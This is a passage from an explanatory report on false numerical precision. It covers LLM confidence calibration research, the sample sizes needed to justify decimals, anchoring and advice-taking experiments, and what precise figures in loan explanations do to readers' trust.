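Here *n_b* is the number of cases in group *b* and *N* is the total. The result depends on how the researcher forms the groups. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked GPT-5.2 how confident it was in its answers to 1,000 multiple-choice questions. For the same answers and confidences, the calibration error was 0.082 with ten groups of equal width, 0.102 with twenty, and 0.051 with ten groups with equal numbers of cases.

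### How many cases a digit costs

Suppose an explanation gives a probability of 73%, and the bank wants to know whether it can tell this from 70%. The midpoint is 71.5%, so it has to measure the observed frequency to within 1.5 points:

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.70 \times 0.30}{0.015^2} \approx 3{,}600$$

If the true frequency is 70%, a sample of 3,600 cases gives a result above 71.5% only about 2.5% of the time. All 3,600 must be predictions at the probability level being checked, so if one prediction in twenty is at that level, the bank needs 72,000 predictions with known outcomes.

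For the loan applicant's 23.7%, the same formula gives:

| Smallest step to justify | Margin needed | Cases near 23.7% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | ±5 points | about 280 |
| 5 points | ±2.5 points | about 1,100 |
| 1 point | ±0.5 points | about 28,000 |
| 0.1 points | ±0.05 points | about 2.8 million |

Few lenders have 2.8 million past borrowers with nearly the same score. The bank can reduce the number it needs by fitting a smooth curve through all its cases instead of forming separate groups, because the curve also uses cases from neighboring levels. The bank then has to assume that the default rate doesn't jump between those levels.

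### A calibrated system and one person's number

Calibration is a property of groups, so even millions of cases would not justify the number for this applicant. Suppose half of the people with predictions near 23.7% have held their jobs for years and default 12% of the time, while the other half started recently and default 35.4% of the time. The average is 23.7%, so the model passes the calibration check, although its number is far off for both halves. The bank can repeat the check for each half, but every split leaves fewer cases to check against.

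*Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about language models with a simulation of 100,000 questions of varying difficulty, each with ten answers. One method of estimating confidence used only the difficulty of the question. Its calibration error was 0.01, and a right answer got a higher confidence than a wrong one 83% of the time. But it gave right and wrong answers to the same question the same confidence, so it was useless for judging a particular answer.

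The Brier score shows this difference because, for grouped predictions, it splits into parts:

$$\text{Brier} = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}$$

Reliability is the average squared gap between stated and observed frequencies, so lower is better. Resolution is high when observed frequencies differ a lot between groups, which means the number separates likely cases from unlikely ones. Uncertainty depends only on how common the outcome is.

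In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) measured these parts for small Qwen2.5 models on 842 questions, using two signals. One came from labels such as "certain" and "mostly guessing", which they converted to probabilities. The other was how well ten sampled answers agreed.

| Signal | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
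|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence labels | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.008 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

The labels were better calibrated but had half the resolution. The models answered only 28% of the questions correctly, and the confidence from the labels mostly stayed near 28%.

### Token probabilities

Token probabilities can be miscalibrated, although they seem more objective than stated confidence because software reads them directly from the model. Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, tested them on prompts in which the numbers determine the right probability. In one, somebody draws a marble from a bag of 98 blue and 99 red, so "red" should get about 50%. GPT-4o gave it 99.7%. GPT-4o mini often favored the first option in the prompt, regardless of the numbers, and Llama 3.1 8B favored the second.

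Those models are now several generations old, but later work found a problem that affects any use of token probabilities. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took answers from five open models on four sets of questions and changed only the text before the answer. The answers' average token probability was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced them. Compared with the models' accuracy, the probabilities after the bare question were usually too low, and those after the original prompt were too high in all 20 combinations of model and question set. In eight of the 20, the change of context also reversed which looked better calibrated, token probability or stated confidence.

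A bank that prints a token probability therefore has to record the whole prompt and run the calibration check with that prompt.

### How well calibrated stated confidence is

Stated confidence is easier to get, since the bank only has to ask. For *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions, three times each, and asked for the probability that each answer was correct. The prompt explained that 100 means certain, 50 a coin flip and 25 a random guess among the four options. Some questions were practically unanswerable, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. These are some of the results:

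| | Accuracy | Calibration error (± standard deviation across runs) |
|---|---|---|
| One human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 |
| GPT-5 | 76.6% | 0.067 ± 0.010 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 ± 0.009 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 ± 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 ± 0.010 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 ± 0.023 |

The gap between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 is much smaller than the variation between runs. The best models' percentages were off by about 7 points on average, which is too large an error to distinguish 73% from 70%. Newer models are not always better calibrated, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite is one example.

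Results for one model can also differ greatly between tasks. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, asked models 41 questions about financial documents, three times each. GPT-5.6-sol gave all 123 of its answers a confidence of at least 90, averaging 98.5, but only 82.9% were right. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), the same model's average confidence was within 0.1 points of its accuracy. Most models from a month earlier were overconfident on that task, by up to 29 points. So the bank can't rely on published calibration results, however good, and has to test the model on its own loan applications.

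Claude Fable 5 did better on the documents. When it gave a confidence of 90 or more, its average confidence was 94.5 and 94.8% of its answers were right. When it gave 80 to 89, it was right in 13 of 20 cases, which are too few to conclude much from, especially as some repeat the same question.

Grading mistakes also distort these figures, because a correct answer marked wrong looks like overconfidence. Sánchez's automatic grader rejected "$8.4M" where the answer key had "$8.4 million". Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, checked every apparent error on 100 trivia questions by hand and dropped one disputed question. Accuracy rose from 86% to 91% for DeepSeek Flash and from 88% to 92% for Claude Sonnet 5. After these corrections, the calibration error of the models' stated confidence was only 0.029 and 0.048, respectively.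 Each model made fewer than ten real errors, so these are rough estimates.

### Round values

Models rarely state a confidence like 73%. Dai and Wang asked six models to give their confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100 on about 3,100 questions. Each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values, and its three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its answers. Between 89% and 97% of all answers were multiples of five. When the scale ran from 0 to 73, most answers were still multiples of five.

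The confidence values that the models gave most often were also too high. GPT-5.2 gave a confidence of 95 for 42% of its answers, and 85% of those were correct. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 for 68% of its answers, and 79% of those were correct. Using a scale from 0 to 20 reduced the calibration error of all six models, for example from 0.08 to 0.05 for GPT-5.2.

Models may prefer round confidences because of their training text. Lovering and colleagues found that numbers ending in 5 are more common in training text than numbers ending in 7, and Dai and Wang suggest that this causes the preference. Dai and Wang also showed that two open models give most of their token probability to multiples of five, which fits the explanation but doesn't prove it.

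Clustering makes calibration easier to check, because many cases share one value. GPT-5.2 stated 95% about 1,300 times, which is enough to measure its actual accuracy of 85% to within about 2 points. A bank with data like this could print 85% in place of 95%. It would need a separate figure for each kind of question, because accuracy was 89% on general knowledge, 85% on math and 81% on questions about common misconceptions.

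If an explanation does contain "73% confident", the number may well come from averaging or converting other numbers.

### Rewording the question and asking again

Confidence in a fixed answer changes little when the same prompt is rerun. When Kim and Kang put a model's own answer back into the prompt and had it write the probability again, the figure changed by at most 0.022.

Rewording the prompt has a larger effect. Meyer and colleagues kept each answer fixed and asked for the confidence in two other ways, one of which was to ask for the probability that the answer was wrong. The scores changed by 0.043 to 0.084 on average, depending on the model and the wording. Between 4% and 9% of the answers crossed a threshold of 0.8, so a system that shows only answers with at least 80% confidence would have shown them under one wording and hidden them under another.

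*Look It Up* (2025) is more reassuring. It compared two similar wordings on 100 questions, and the confidences GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet gave under the two wordings had correlations of 0.84 to 0.88. But correlation ignores constant shifts, so one wording could still produce confidences ten points higher on average.

Changing the form of the question can remove the agreement almost completely. Ghosh and colleagues asked for confidence as a number, as a label and as a choice between answering and passing, and the correlations between the three were −0.07 to 0.25. Of 15,000 numerical confidences, 13,121 were 90 or higher. In 27% of those cases, the model chose to pass when a right answer earned one point, a wrong answer cost two and passing scored zero. With a probability *p* of being right, answering earns on average

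$$p - 2(1-p) = 3p - 2$$

points, so passing makes sense only if *p* is below 2/3. A model that states 90% and then passes has contradicted itself. These were small models, with at most 7 billion parameters, and frontier models may be more consistent.

The bank can run the same tests on its own prompt. If the stated confidence for one application ranges from 85% to 95% across five reasonable wordings, the bank can't justify printing 92%.

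### When calibration data are missing or too few

Without outcomes to check it against, the bank can report 0.237 only as the model's output. It also can't treat a confident tone as evidence that the number is right. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, asked five open models 142 factual questions, each in a clear version and in one that left out essential information. Of the wrong answers, 75% contained no hedge such as "I think" or "might".

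Some checks can be done without outcome data. The bank can ask the model separately how likely it is that "refuse" is the right answer and how likely it is that "approve" is. The two percentages should add up to about 100%. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), the confidences for four mutually exclusive options added up to between 198% and 315% on average when the model was judging its own answers. Xia and colleagues propose checking that confidence stays the same when the prompt or answer is reworded, and changes when the answer has a different meaning. Most of the methods they tested did well on rewording but badly on changes of meaning. A number that fails such a check shouldn't appear in an explanation, though one that passes may still be poorly calibrated.

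With a few dozen outcomes, the bank can report the count, as it can for replacement tests. If 9 of 40 similar borrowers defaulted, the true rate is probably between 12% and 38%. Showing that one group defaults more often than another takes far fewer cases than estimating a precise percentage. If one group defaults 24% of the time and another 15%, about 300 cases in each give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That would justify telling someone in the first group that their risk is higher than average, but not that it is 23.7%.

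A small number of correct answers is not enough to support a high confidence percentage. Suppose the language model stated 99% confidence on 30 loan applications and a loan officer agreed with all 30 answers. The true error rate could still be almost 10%. The bank would need about 300 cases without an error to support the 99% figure.

A bank doesn't see whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, however long it waits. It could lend to a small random sample of people it would normally refuse and record who repays, but some of those loans would fail. Without such a sample, its calibration data cover only the people it approved, so an explanation for a refused applicant should not present a figure such as 23.7% as a tested probability.

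## How exact numbers affect trust and advice-taking

If the bank prints "23.7%" when its records support only a range of about 24% to 29%, many readers will take the extra digit as a sign that somebody measured carefully. In some experiments, extra digits made people trust a number more and stay closer to it, but in others they made people believe it less.

### Why digits look like knowledge

The philosopher Paul Grice argued in 1975 that listeners expect speakers to give as much information as a conversation needs and to claim only what they have evidence for. Someone who says a city is 2,611 miles away therefore seems to have looked it up.

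*Number Preference, Precision and Implicit Confidence* (Welsh, Navarro and Begg, 2011) compares this expectation with a rule from the physical sciences, where a reading is accurate to within half of its smallest unit. By that rule, "9 km" for the height of Mount Everest means 8.5 to 9.5 km, and "8,925 m" means 8,924.5 to 8,925.5 m. The paper uses 8,844.43 m as the true height, so "9 km" is right and "8,925 m" is wrong, even though 8,925 m is closer. Likewise, 23.7% means 23.65% to 23.75%, a margin of 0.05 points. The calibration check on 1,000 similar loans had a margin of 2.7 points, more than 50 times as wide.

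Listeners can learn something from digits only if speakers give more of them when they are surer. Welsh and colleagues tested this with 40 people, who read 40 facts with four-digit answers, then answered 20 questions about them from memory and rated their confidence in each answer. No correct answer ended in a zero, but 410 of the 800 answers people gave did. The researchers treated answers with fewer zeros at the end as more precise. Precision correlated with confidence at 0.42 on average, and the correlation was positive for 31 of the 40 people. Precision correlated more weakly with accuracy, at 0.22.

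Seven people who always answered to the last digit were off by 23.3% on average, compared with 12.6% for everyone else. Welsh and colleagues suspect that the seven filled in final digits at random when they didn't know them. Software that prints a fixed number of decimals has the same effect on a reader, however good or bad the estimate is.

People can also read round numbers too literally. Welsh and colleagues reanalyzed older data in which 123 petroleum professionals gave ranges they were 80% sure contained the true value, but only 42% of the ranges did. When Welsh and colleagues treated the end points as approximate and widened each range by half of its smallest unit, 51% contained the true value. Part of the professionals' apparent overconfidence came from researchers treating rounded end points, such as those in "100 to 500", as exact.

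### Smaller steps from a precise starting point

An anchor is a number that people see before making their own estimate. People often start at the anchor and move away from it in mental steps until they reach a plausible value. In *Precision of the anchor influences the amount of adjustment*, Janiszewski and Uy (2008) argue that a precise anchor brings to mind a scale with finer divisions, so the same number of steps covers less distance. This explanation does not involve any belief about the source of the number.

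Suppose a loan officer thinks a risk estimate is too low and raises it in three steps. Starting from 20%, the officer might use five-point steps and reach 35%. Starting from 23.7%, the officer might use one-point steps and reach 26.7%. The officer ends up closer to the precise estimate without thinking it was based on better information.

In their first experiment, 43 students adjusted less from precise anchors than from a round one, and the type of anchor accounted for about 35% of the variation in adjustment. In a third experiment, 45 students received information that made the round anchor more credible, but they still stayed closer to the precise one, as the step explanation predicts. Janiszewski and Uy also analyzed 12,581 home sales and found that the precision of the list price had a detectable effect on the sale price. This effect was far smaller than in the laboratory, explaining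 only about 0.2% of the variation that the list price left unexplained.

Unlike the knowledge explanation, the step explanation predicts a wider gap between round and precise anchors when people have a reason to adjust a lot. They take more steps, and each extra step adds more distance on the coarse scale than on the fine one. Janiszewski and Uy found this wider gap with 59 participants and again with 149, although the second result only just reached significance (p = 0.047).

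A later replication with 120 participants found that people adjusted less from precise anchors, but the gap did not grow. FORRT's *Precision of the Anchor Influences the Amount of Adjustment*, in an online atlas of replications, counts this as a success. Replication Index's *Estimating Reproducibility of Psychology (No. 111)* (2018) calls that a coding mistake, because the growing gap was the original experiment's main finding. Each is partly right, since the effect of precision replicated but the prediction that would have supported the step explanation failed. That failure is not conclusive, because a difference between two gaps is hard to detect with 30 people in each group.

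A bank could tell readers that its program always prints one decimal. This warning should weaken the digits' effect if they work by suggesting knowledge, but it would change nothing if they work by shrinking the steps.

### Precise advisers and precise offers

In 2014, Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer tested whether people take more precise numbers as a sign of confidence. In their first experiment, according to InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence*, 187 undergraduates saw answers to ten questions. They judged people who gave answers like 2,611 miles to be more confident than people who gave answers like 2,600 miles.

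In the second experiment, 163 paid participants guessed the prices of products in a game modeled on the television show *The Price Is Right*. They saw suggestions from audience members, some round ($60) and some precise ($63), and then chose which audience members would advise them in later rounds. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me*, they clearly preferred the precise advisers. They judged by the digits, since nothing else showed who knew more about prices.

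Oppenheimer cautioned in InvestmentNews that more specific statements are easier to get wrong, and that people may later distrust a confident speaker who turns out to be wrong.

Mason, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Precise offers are potent anchors*, studied the first offer in a negotiation. In four experiments, participants imagined receiving a round offer or a slightly higher or lower precise one, and then made a counteroffer. These are the average distances between the offer and the counteroffer:

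| Scenario | Participants | Offers | After a round offer | After a precise offer | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buying bracelets at a bazaar | 280 | $20, or $19 and $21 | $9.54 | $8.17 | 3.0% |
| Buying coffee for a hotel | 257 | $10, or $9 and $11 | $2.56 | $1.97 | 4.6% |
| The same, with managers and business students | 85 | $10, or $9.85 and $10.15 | $4.36 | $3.49 | 5.2% |
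| Selling a textbook | 247 | $20, or $19.85 and $20.15 | $10.56 | $7.79 | 7.3% |

The effect went in the same direction every time, but precision explained only a few percent of the variation in counteroffers. The textbook result is the least certain because the researchers excluded 99 people who failed a check that asked them to repeat the offer, compared with 15 in the bracelet experiment. Since $20.15 is harder to remember than $20, the check may have removed different numbers of people from the two groups.

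Mason and colleagues also had 130 pairs of people negotiate the price of a car. The buyer made the first offer in 74 pairs, and about half of these buyers were told to name a precise figure. Sellers who received a precise offer asked for $3,197 more than the offer on average, compared with $4,235 for sellers who received a round one, a medium-sized difference of 0.57 standard deviations. Final prices were also closer to the opening offer when it was precise, by 0.49 standard deviations.

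But the buyers with precise figures had also opened about $600 higher. Final prices averaged $12,932 after precise offers and $13,022 after round ones, and the $90 gap could easily be due to chance. So precision kept sellers closer to the offer but did not clearly save buyers money.

In a last experiment, the same team looked into why. They had 238 people imagine selling a used car to someone who offered $2,000, $1,865 or $2,135, and then rate how much thought and research the buyer had put into the offer. Participants gave higher ratings to buyers who made precise offers, and those ratings accounted for part of the effect on their counteroffers. The step explanation may also contribute.

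### Exact numbers as advice

Unlike someone making an offer, who wants something from the other person, an adviser at least claims to help. Schultze and Loschelder (2020), in *How numeric advice precision affects advice taking*, tested precision in advice with 195 people. Before collecting data, they registered two competing predictions. Either people would follow advice more as it became more precise, or they would do so only up to a point, after which extra digits would make them follow it less.

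The results supported a weak form of the first prediction. Advice-taking did not fall as precision rose, but it did not rise with every extra digit either. People who thought the advice was better followed it more, and this judgment statistically accounted for the effect of precision. The researchers did not manipulate the judgment, so they do not claim that it caused the effect. The pattern fits Bailey and colleagues' finding that information suggesting the advice was good was the only unique predictor of the weight of advice.

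Kim, Giroux and Lee (2021), in *When do you trust AI?*, studied the effect of precise numbers in recommendations from AI systems. In five studies, consumers rated information with precise numbers more highly than information with imprecise ones, and said they were more likely to act on it. In three of the studies, the researchers found that trust explained the effect. The effect depended on the accuracy of the AI's information in one study and on the objective quality of the recommended product in another.

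These studies are the closest to a bank's explanations, because the numbers come from a machine. But they measured evaluations and intentions, which are closer to trust than to reliance. They also concerned products, which shoppers can often judge without the AI, while a loan applicant can't look up her own probability of default.

### When decimals lower belief

The evidence against decimals comes from a much larger experiment about the reader's own risk. Witteman, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2011) began *Risk Estimates From an Online Risk Calculator Are More Believable* with the problem that a 55-year-old woman who consulted two websites about her ten-year risk of breast cancer could get 2.1% from one and 5.05399% from the other.

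Researchers asked 3,422 American adults to imagine using an online calculator for kidney cancer. The participants answered questions about real risk factors and then saw a lifetime risk of about 2%, which the program had chosen at random, with zero to three decimals. Extra decimals put the number slightly above 2% for half of the participants and slightly below for the other half. All participants rated how believable the number was from 1 to 6. About ten minutes later, after an unrelated survey, the researchers asked them without warning to recall it.

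| Decimals | Number shown | Average believability | Rated it highly believable | Recalled it exactly | Recalled it to within 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 4.35 | 52% | 93% | 96% |
| 1 | 2.1% or 1.9% | 4.24 | 45% | 83% | 94% |
| 2 | 2.13% or 1.87% | 4.21 | 45% | 70% | 95% |
| 3 | 2.133% or 1.867% | 4.19 | 42% | 43% | 94% |

The whole number was the most believable, but the differences are small. The gap between zero and three decimals is 0.16 points on the six-point scale, or about 0.13 standard deviations. The exact-recall column partly reflects how much harder it is to remember four digits than one. The last column is a fairer test because it counts anything between about 1% and 3% as correct. There, too, people remembered the whole number slightly better than the others.

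Extra decimals also made the risk feel larger. On a slider from 0 (extremely small) to 1 (extremely large), the average rating was 0.21 for the whole number and 0.26 for the figure with three decimals. It made no significant difference whether the decimals raised or lowered the figure, so a risk of 1.867% tended to feel larger than one of 2%. Witteman and colleagues speculate that more digits give an impression of a larger quantity.

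Each participant then saw a second estimate with a different number of decimals and compared it with the first. Most people saw no difference. Those who did more often judged the number with more decimals to be more scientific (20% of participants, against 11% for the number with fewer) and more accurate (17% against 13%). On believability, 80% called the two equal, 11% chose the number with fewer decimals and 9% the one with more.

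Round numbers may have the advantage because they take less effort to process. *The Power and Peril of Precise vs. Round Health Message Interventions* presents this as a competing prediction to the idea that precise numbers signal confidence. People respond faster to round numbers, and they tend to like things more when they are easy to process. Witteman and colleagues add that it is odd to speak of one person's risk, since a patient either gets cancer or doesn't, and that decimals make it harder to connect a population statistic with that outcome. They compare this with the old joke about the average family having 2.2 children.

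Another experiment supports the recall result with larger numbers. In *Round Numbers Can Sharpen Cognition*, as *Psychological AI* summarizes it, participants read news articles with either exact or rounded figures. One article reported that the University of California had offered places to 28,752 of 41,282 transfer applicants, and the rounded version gave 30,000 of 40,000. People who read the rounded version later recalled numbers closer to the exact ones, which they had never seen. They also estimated the percentage of applicants with an offer more accurately, even though the rounded figures work out to 75% and the exact ones to 69.6%.

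### Experts and overly precise offers

Loschelder, Friese and colleagues (2016), in *The Too-Much-Precision Effect*, found a second group of cases in which extra digits backfire. In five experiments, some with professionals and amateurs and some with professionals only, a seller or job candidate made an opening offer. The more precise the offer, the more the amateurs were willing to pay. The professionals were also willing to pay more as precision rose to a moderate level, but less as it rose further.

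In one experiment, 207 jewelers and goldsmiths and 225 people from unrelated occupations saw a diamond necklace with an asking price of about €180,000. The price had between two digits (€180,000) and eight (for example, €178,263.62). For the amateurs, a straight line fitted the data, and each additional digit added about €3,600 to the amount they would pay. For the experts, the best fit was a curve:

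$$\text{willingness to pay} = 59.95 + 26.39\,d - 2.58\,d^2$$

in thousands of euros, where *d* is the number of digits. It gives about €102,000 for two digits, €127,000 for five and €106,000 for eight. The peak is at 26.39/(2 × 2.58) = 5.1 digits, which corresponds to a price like €178,250.

Cents did not cause the drop in what buyers would pay, because it also occurred with prices in whole euros. In another experiment, estate agents acting as buyers of a chemical plant would pay an average of €19.6 million when the seller asked for €26,000,000, €22.0 million when the seller asked for €25,750,000, and €19.9 million when the seller asked for €25,748,637.

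The most informative experiment used car mechanics and car salespeople, who both know cars but differ in how often they negotiate. The last row shows what happened when the seller also gave reasons for the precise figure, such as a correction for a small scratch. These are the average amounts they would pay:

| Seller's opening price | Mechanics | Salespeople |
|---|---|---|
| €28,000 | €21,875 | €22,447 |
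| €27,830 or €28,170 | €23,285 | €23,931 |
| €27,837.63 or €28,162.37 | €23,586 | €20,929 |
| The same, with reasons | €24,222 | €23,350 |

Giving reasons raised the salespeople's figure by about €2,400, back to roughly what they would pay after a moderately precise offer, and improved their opinion of the seller's competence. In all five experiments, how competent people thought the other side was statistically explained the effect of precision, while the precision of their own counteroffers, which the researchers used to test for finer mental steps, did not.

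Each group had only about 20 people, so single rows of this table are uncertain, and in two of the five experiments the test for the key difference fell just short of significance. The pooled results are clearer. For amateurs, the correlation between precision and willingness to pay was 0.21 (95% interval 0.12 to 0.29). For experts, the rise and fall had an effect size of 0.23 (0.15 to 0.31), and there was no overall upward trend.

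An explanation of a model's output gives reasons, so a loan officer who would have doubted a figure of 43.4% may accept it after reading that "the system compared 16 combinations of the applicant's data". That sentence can be true without making the ".4" any more reliable. Loschelder and colleagues suggest testing whether even an empty reason would have this effect.

### How the results fit together

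Expertise alone does not explain why these findings differ. The participants in the kidney cancer experiment were ordinary adults, so based on how amateurs responded in the price experiments, we would expect them to have preferred more digits.

The results differ partly because Jerez-Fernandez and colleagues asked about the person who gave the answer, while Witteman and colleagues asked about the answer itself. A reader can think that a sophisticated program produced a figure of 2.133% and still not believe that it describes her own future. A third measure, how far people move from a number, requires neither opinion because people also use the number as a starting point.

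The quantity being estimated also matters. An exact distance or price, such as 2,611 miles or $63, plausibly comes from knowledge because somebody could know the true value, whereas a lifetime risk of cancer has no exact value that anyone could look up. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* describes a principle from Budescu and Wallsten that the precision of an estimate should match the uncertainty of what it predicts, and that a communicator who makes a point prediction about something incalculable loses credibility.

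Whether a number seems to have too many digits depends on local custom. Mason and colleagues checked 1,511 home listings in four American cities and found that fewer than 2% of the prices were precise to the dollar, so a price of €978,781.63 looks odd to an estate agent. Loschelder and colleagues expect that very precise prices would not backfire in stock trading, where they are normal. *Context, precision and social perception* likewise found that what listeners infer about a speaker who says "forty-nine minutes" instead of "fifty" depends on the setting. A model output of 0.237 may seem strange to an applicant but normal to a risk analyst who reads three-decimal outputs every day.

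Readers' reactions depend on more than job experience. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* reports that people who score low on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers, take a forecaster's high confidence as a sign of expertise. High scorers tend to take it as a sign of incompetence, unless the situation allows certainty. The research varied stated confidence, not the number of digits, but if extra digits work by suggesting confidence, they should divide readers the same way. The experts' reaction in the price experiments may therefore come from bargaining experience, knowledge of the usual prices, or a habit of doubting confident claims. *How and Why Different Forms of Expertise Moderate Anchor Precision* points out that the earlier experiments could not separate the effects of bargaining experience and price knowledge.

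Feedback may be the most important difference for a bank. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* reviews studies in which the advantage of a confident source disappears or reverses once people can see how accurate it was. In a price-guessing game, players soon learn whether an adviser who said $63 was right. The loan applicant never finds out whether 23.7% was right, because either outcome is compatible with it, and she can't check whether her debt ratio accounted for 43.4% of the decision. Readers of a falsely precise explanation will therefore rarely get the feedback that would make them trust its source less.

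Given these findings, an applicant who reads "your risk of default is 23.7%" would probably believe it about as much as "24%", or slightly less, and remember it less well. A loan officer who sees 23.7% before making an estimate would probably adjust less from it than from 20% or 25%, unless one decimal is unusual in that office. Both predictions extrapolate from experiments on cancer risks and prices, in which nobody judged an attribution score.

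### Which findings have held up

The best-supported finding is that people move less from a precise number than from a round one. The replication described above reproduced it, and so did Mason and colleagues and the amateurs in the experiments by Loschelder and colleagues. The published record is probably too flattering, though. Loschelder and colleagues counted 49 studies on the question by March 2016, and all 49 had found that more precise numbers were stronger anchors. Even if each study had an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the chance that all 49 would succeed is

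$$0.8^{49} \approx 0.00002$$

so some failed studies probably went unpublished, and the true effect is likely smaller than the average published one.

There is less evidence for the other findings. The preregistered advice study supports the general idea that people take exact numbers as a sign of quality, though it did not repeat the adviser-choice game. The evidence that exact numbers backfire with experts comes mainly from five experiments by one team. The belief result in the kidney cancer experiment comes from a single large sample, and the test on average believability was close to the usual significance threshold (p = 0.03). The experiment's recall results are much stronger statistically, and the news article experiment points the same way.

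A rough base rate is available for findings without a direct replication. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports new tests of 274 claims from papers published between 2009 and 2018, when most of these experiments appeared. In 55% of cases, the replication found a significant result in the original direction. The rate for precision effects could be higher or lower, but a bank should not build a policy on any one of them.

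### Several advisers who agree to the digit

People follow the combined advice of several advisers more than the advice of one. Bengelsdorf, Treffenstädt and Schulz-Hardt, in *Why Do We Follow Multiple Advisors' Advice More Than One Advisor's?* (2025), compare one adviser with three over a series of numerical estimates and include precision as a possible reason for the difference. Three advisers could easily reach "about 40%" separately, so they seem better informed when they all say 43.4%.

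How surprising exact agreement should be depends on how finely the advisers report. Suppose three analysts estimate a percentage independently, and their estimates vary around the same average with a standard deviation σ of 3 points. If they report to the nearest *w* points and *w* is small compared with σ, the chance that all three report the same number is about

$$P \approx \frac{w^2}{2\pi\sqrt{3}\,\sigma^2}$$

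This is about 1 in 100 for whole percentages and about 1 in 10,000 for one decimal. If they round to the nearest ten points, they agree about half the time.

Analysts who work independently with errors of this size are therefore very unlikely to agree to the decimal. If they do agree, either each can find the exact answer or they share a source. Three people who give the same distance to the mile may well have looked it up. An attribution share has no reference value to look up, so a shared source is more likely.

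When several programs report the same exact number, they may be repeating one calculation. If a bank's letter, website and chatbot all tell an applicant that her debt ratio accounts for 43.4% of the decision, they probably all took the number from the same SHAP table. She may count three confirmations, but there was only one calculation, and if a different background sample had moved the share to 47%, all three would have changed. Three reruns with new background samples that gave 43.4%, 43.1% and 43.6% would be better evidence for "43%" than three identical copies, even though the reruns differ slightly.

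## What numerical explanations do to readers' decisions, and the part numeracy plays

Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2021), in *The Who in XAI*, tested how people respond to an explanation made of nothing but numbers. (XAI is short for explainable AI.) Participants imagined that they were space explorers trapped on another planet. They watched videos of three robots crossing a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava to fetch food. All three robots took exactly the same steps and differed only in the text that appeared as they moved:

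- **Reasons:** ordinary sentences about why the robot acted, such as having to wait for a gap between the boulders.
- **Plain statements:** only the action itself, such as "I will stand still."
- **Numbers:** a column of unlabeled figures with up to eight decimals, such as 1.32998974.

The figures were Q-values, a program's learned estimates of how much future reward each action will bring. The program picks the action with the highest Q-value, so the numbers came from the real decision process, but they don't show why one action is better than another. The researchers did not tell participants what the numbers were or which action each one belonged to.

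The participants were 96 students in a university AI course and 83 online workers with no knowledge of programming or AI. Everyone ranked the three robots from first to third on five questions. The robot that gave reasons ranked highest and the numerical robot ranked lowest overall. The odds of a higher rank were 5.5 times as high for reasons as for plain statements, and 2.66 times as high for plain statements as for numbers.

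So people did not like the numbers much. Their faith in them shows up in the comparison between the numerical robot and the one that made plain statements:

| Question | Preferred by AI students | Preferred by people without an AI background |
|---|---|---|
| Which is easier to understand? | Plain statements | Plain statements |
| Which is friendlier? | Plain statements | Plain statements |
| Which is more intelligent? | Numbers | No clear preference |
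| Which inspires more confidence in its ability? | No clear preference | Plain statements |
| Which deserves a second chance after failing? | No clear preference | Plain statements |

The AI students found the numbers harder to understand than the plain statements but thought the robot that gave numbers was more intelligent. The other group preferred the plain statements on every question except intelligence.

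Participants also explained their rankings in writing. Many AI students took the numbers as a sign of an algorithm and thought they could use them for debugging, even when they could not say what the numbers meant. A few worked out that the robot always took the action with the highest number. In the other group, some people thought the robot was intelligent because they couldn't understand it, and some associated numbers with precision and words with subjectivity.

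The evidence for these reasons is weaker than the evidence for the rankings, because the researchers do not report how many people gave each reason. The claim that an AI background makes people more impressed by numbers also needs qualifying. Across all five questions, the students' odds of ranking the numerical robot higher were about twice the other group's, but on intelligence alone, the two groups' rankings of that robot did not differ significantly (p = 0.18).

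Participants in the experiment did not have to act on a robot's explanation, so the rankings are closer to a measure of trust than of reliance. The design also can't separate the effect of showing eight decimals from the effect of using unlabeled numbers at all.

### Explainability pitfalls

Ehsan and Riedl call an effect like this an explainability pitfall, meaning a harmful effect that the explanation's designers neither intended nor foresaw. They contrast it with a dark pattern, a design that deliberately tricks people. The researchers showed the Q-values in good faith and did not expect incomprehensible numbers to improve anyone's opinion of a robot.

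The same letter can be a pitfall or a dark pattern, depending on why the bank reports the decimal. If the bank prints "43.4%" because its template happens to use one decimal place, any undue trust that results is a pitfall. If the bank learns that applicants complain less when they see a decimal, and keeps it for that reason, the letter becomes a dark pattern.

Pitfalls are hard to find in advance because they only appear once people have read the explanation. Ehsan and Riedl suggest designing explanations that make readers think instead of just accepting them, for example by asking what-if questions. A loan officer who reads that the debt ratio mattered most could be asked to predict the model's output for a lower debt ratio before seeing it. They also suggest training designers and readers to recognize pitfalls, but they did not test either remedy.

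### How researchers measure numeracy

Readers differ not only in their knowledge of AI but also in numeracy, the ability to understand and use numbers, especially probabilities and percentages. Researchers who study risk communication more often look at numeracy.

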